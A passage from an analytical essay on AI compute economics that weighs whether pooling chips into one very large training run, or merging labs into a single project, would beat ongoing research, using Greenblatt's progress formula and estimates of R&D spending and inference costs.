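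Radar Digital also gives scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had lower loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A project that put its compute into pretraining at the expense of the later stages could reach a record-low loss and still produce a mediocre assistant.

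Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Ten points near the top of a capability index may be worth much more or much less than ten points lower down. So a project could forecast its model's loss fairly well, but not which new tasks the model would be able to do, and those tasks are presumably the reason for running the project.

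### The experiments a large run would displace

Labs could already run much larger final runs than they do, but they choose to spend the compute on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. About 10% of the $5 billion paid for the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, trial runs and models that were never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similarly small shares for final runs at two Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, calculated from stock-market filings. Final runs keep their chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the arithmetic is higher than their share of the spending.

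According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its spending on research and development compute was due to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use as much compute as at least 100 such models. If methods become three times as compute-efficient each year, a lab could match the 10²⁸ run with 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years of research. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would take two years. But the lab would need chips for experiments during that time.

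A simple model helps to estimate what stopping the experiments would cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

If a lab gives 90% of its research compute to the big run for 100 days, the formula predicts that progress will slow to 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of its normal speed, so the lab loses about 65 days of progress. If better methods normally bring threefold to tenfold gains a year, that loss is equivalent to having 1.2 to 1.5 times less compute. A 5-fold increase in compute is worth much more, so the trade looks good for the model being trained.

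The delay in research carries over to every later model, though, whereas the extra compute helps only while the project keeps the chips. The exponents are also guesses, and the formula treats all compute as interchangeable. In practice, some experiments only make sense at large scale, and others are tests that the big run depends on. Stopping those tests before the run starts would hurt the run more than the freed compute would help it.

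### How compute and better models speed up research

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits with the statement about algorithms because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress also comes from scale. Davidson gives an example, with invented numbers, of a mixture-of-experts design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many methods behave like this, a much larger run would get more out of existing ideas, and simple scaling laws would underestimate its performance.

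A supporter of the big run can also argue that a better model would make up for the lost research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, as evidence that AI has already about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the new model made a lab's research labor twice as productive as it would otherwise have been, then by Greenblatt's formula progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 46%. The lab would recover the lost 65 days in about 140 days and be ahead after that.

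Doubling would be a large gain from a model that is perhaps half a year ahead of its time. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli also argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the growth in research compute, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. If that is right, AI's usefulness for research partly undermines the argument for the big run, because it means research loses more when its chips are taken away.

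### A gain that comes only once

After the jump, growth slows to the pace of chip production, about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with the usual fivefold or so for the largest runs. If a project made a fivefold jump, kept all its chips, and then grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer that started at the project's old size and kept growing fivefold a year would catch up in about 2.3 years.

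That developer couldn't keep up the pace forever, because it has grown partly by taking a larger share of the same chips. Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Epoch AI estimates that once the two labs can't take a larger share, sustaining fourfold growth would require investment in AI chips and data centers to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Consolidation would therefore mostly bring forward growth that would have happened anyway.

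A project that returns its chips gains less, because it gets one model and its next run goes back to ordinary size. Competitors can also copy what works. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns from the leaders can skip much of the exploration. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on.

When the chips return to inference, they have to run a much larger model. By the Chinchilla rule, a dense model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP has ten times the parameters of one trained with 10²⁶, so each token it generates takes about ten times the arithmetic. If a lab moved all its users to the new model, the same chips could handle only about a tenth of the traffic. At one byte per parameter, the model alone would fill the memory of about 50 Blackwells or 115 H100s, and users' text would need more. The model would be hard to run at all in older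 inference halls with poor networks. The lab would also have already lost revenue by cutting inference during training.

A lab could reduce this cost by training a sparse model, or by distilling the large model into a cheaper one for most users. It could also use the same 10²⁸ FLOP to train a smaller model. A model with 3 trillion parameters would cost a third as much to run but would need about 560 trillion tokens of training data. With four passes over the data, that is 140 trillion unique tokens, so the smaller model would make the shortage of text worse.

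### One merged project or several

A government that consolidated several labs' chips would also have to decide who does the research. Merging the labs' research teams would end some duplicated work, because competing labs keep their results secret and so repeat one another's experiments and failures. A merged project could run each experiment once and put its best people on the hardest problems.

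The case against merging is that it would remove selection among labs. How quickly a lab progresses depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to test, how to find bugs and when to abandon a run. Nobody knows beforehand which organization will make them well. While several labs compete, the best one sets the pace of the frontier, and merging them would make that pace depend on a single management.

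Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of when a merged project would progress faster than the best of several separate labs. Suppose five labs of equal size merge their compute, and a research team the size of one lab's uses all of it. With five times the compute, the team progresses 5^0.45, or about 2.1, times as fast as a typical lab. Now suppose that labs differ in quality. If a lab one standard deviation above the middle progresses 1.5 times as fast as a typical lab, the best of five would be about 1.6 times as fast, and the merged project would be faster. If that lab progresses twice as fast, the best of five would be about 2.2 times as fast, slightly faster than the merged project.

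The differences between real labs seem large. Grok 4 took at least five times as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models, though a year of better methods explains part of that gap.

The calculation understates the case for merging by leaving out the extra staff a merger would bring, but overstates it by assuming the merged team would be as well run as a typical private lab. A government project would probably have more bureaucracy, and people who dislike working for it could leave. Everyone would also depend on the same recipe, so one bad design decision or undetected fault could spoil the whole effort, whereas five separate labs are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

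Merging the research teams looks like a mistake for a single 100-day run. The disruption would come first, as engineers from rival companies argued over whose code to use, and the benefits of shared research would take much longer to arrive. A government in a hurry would do better to give the chips to the lab with the best record and let its existing team run the job. It could still pick the wrong lab, and the other labs would have fewer chips to show that they could have done better.
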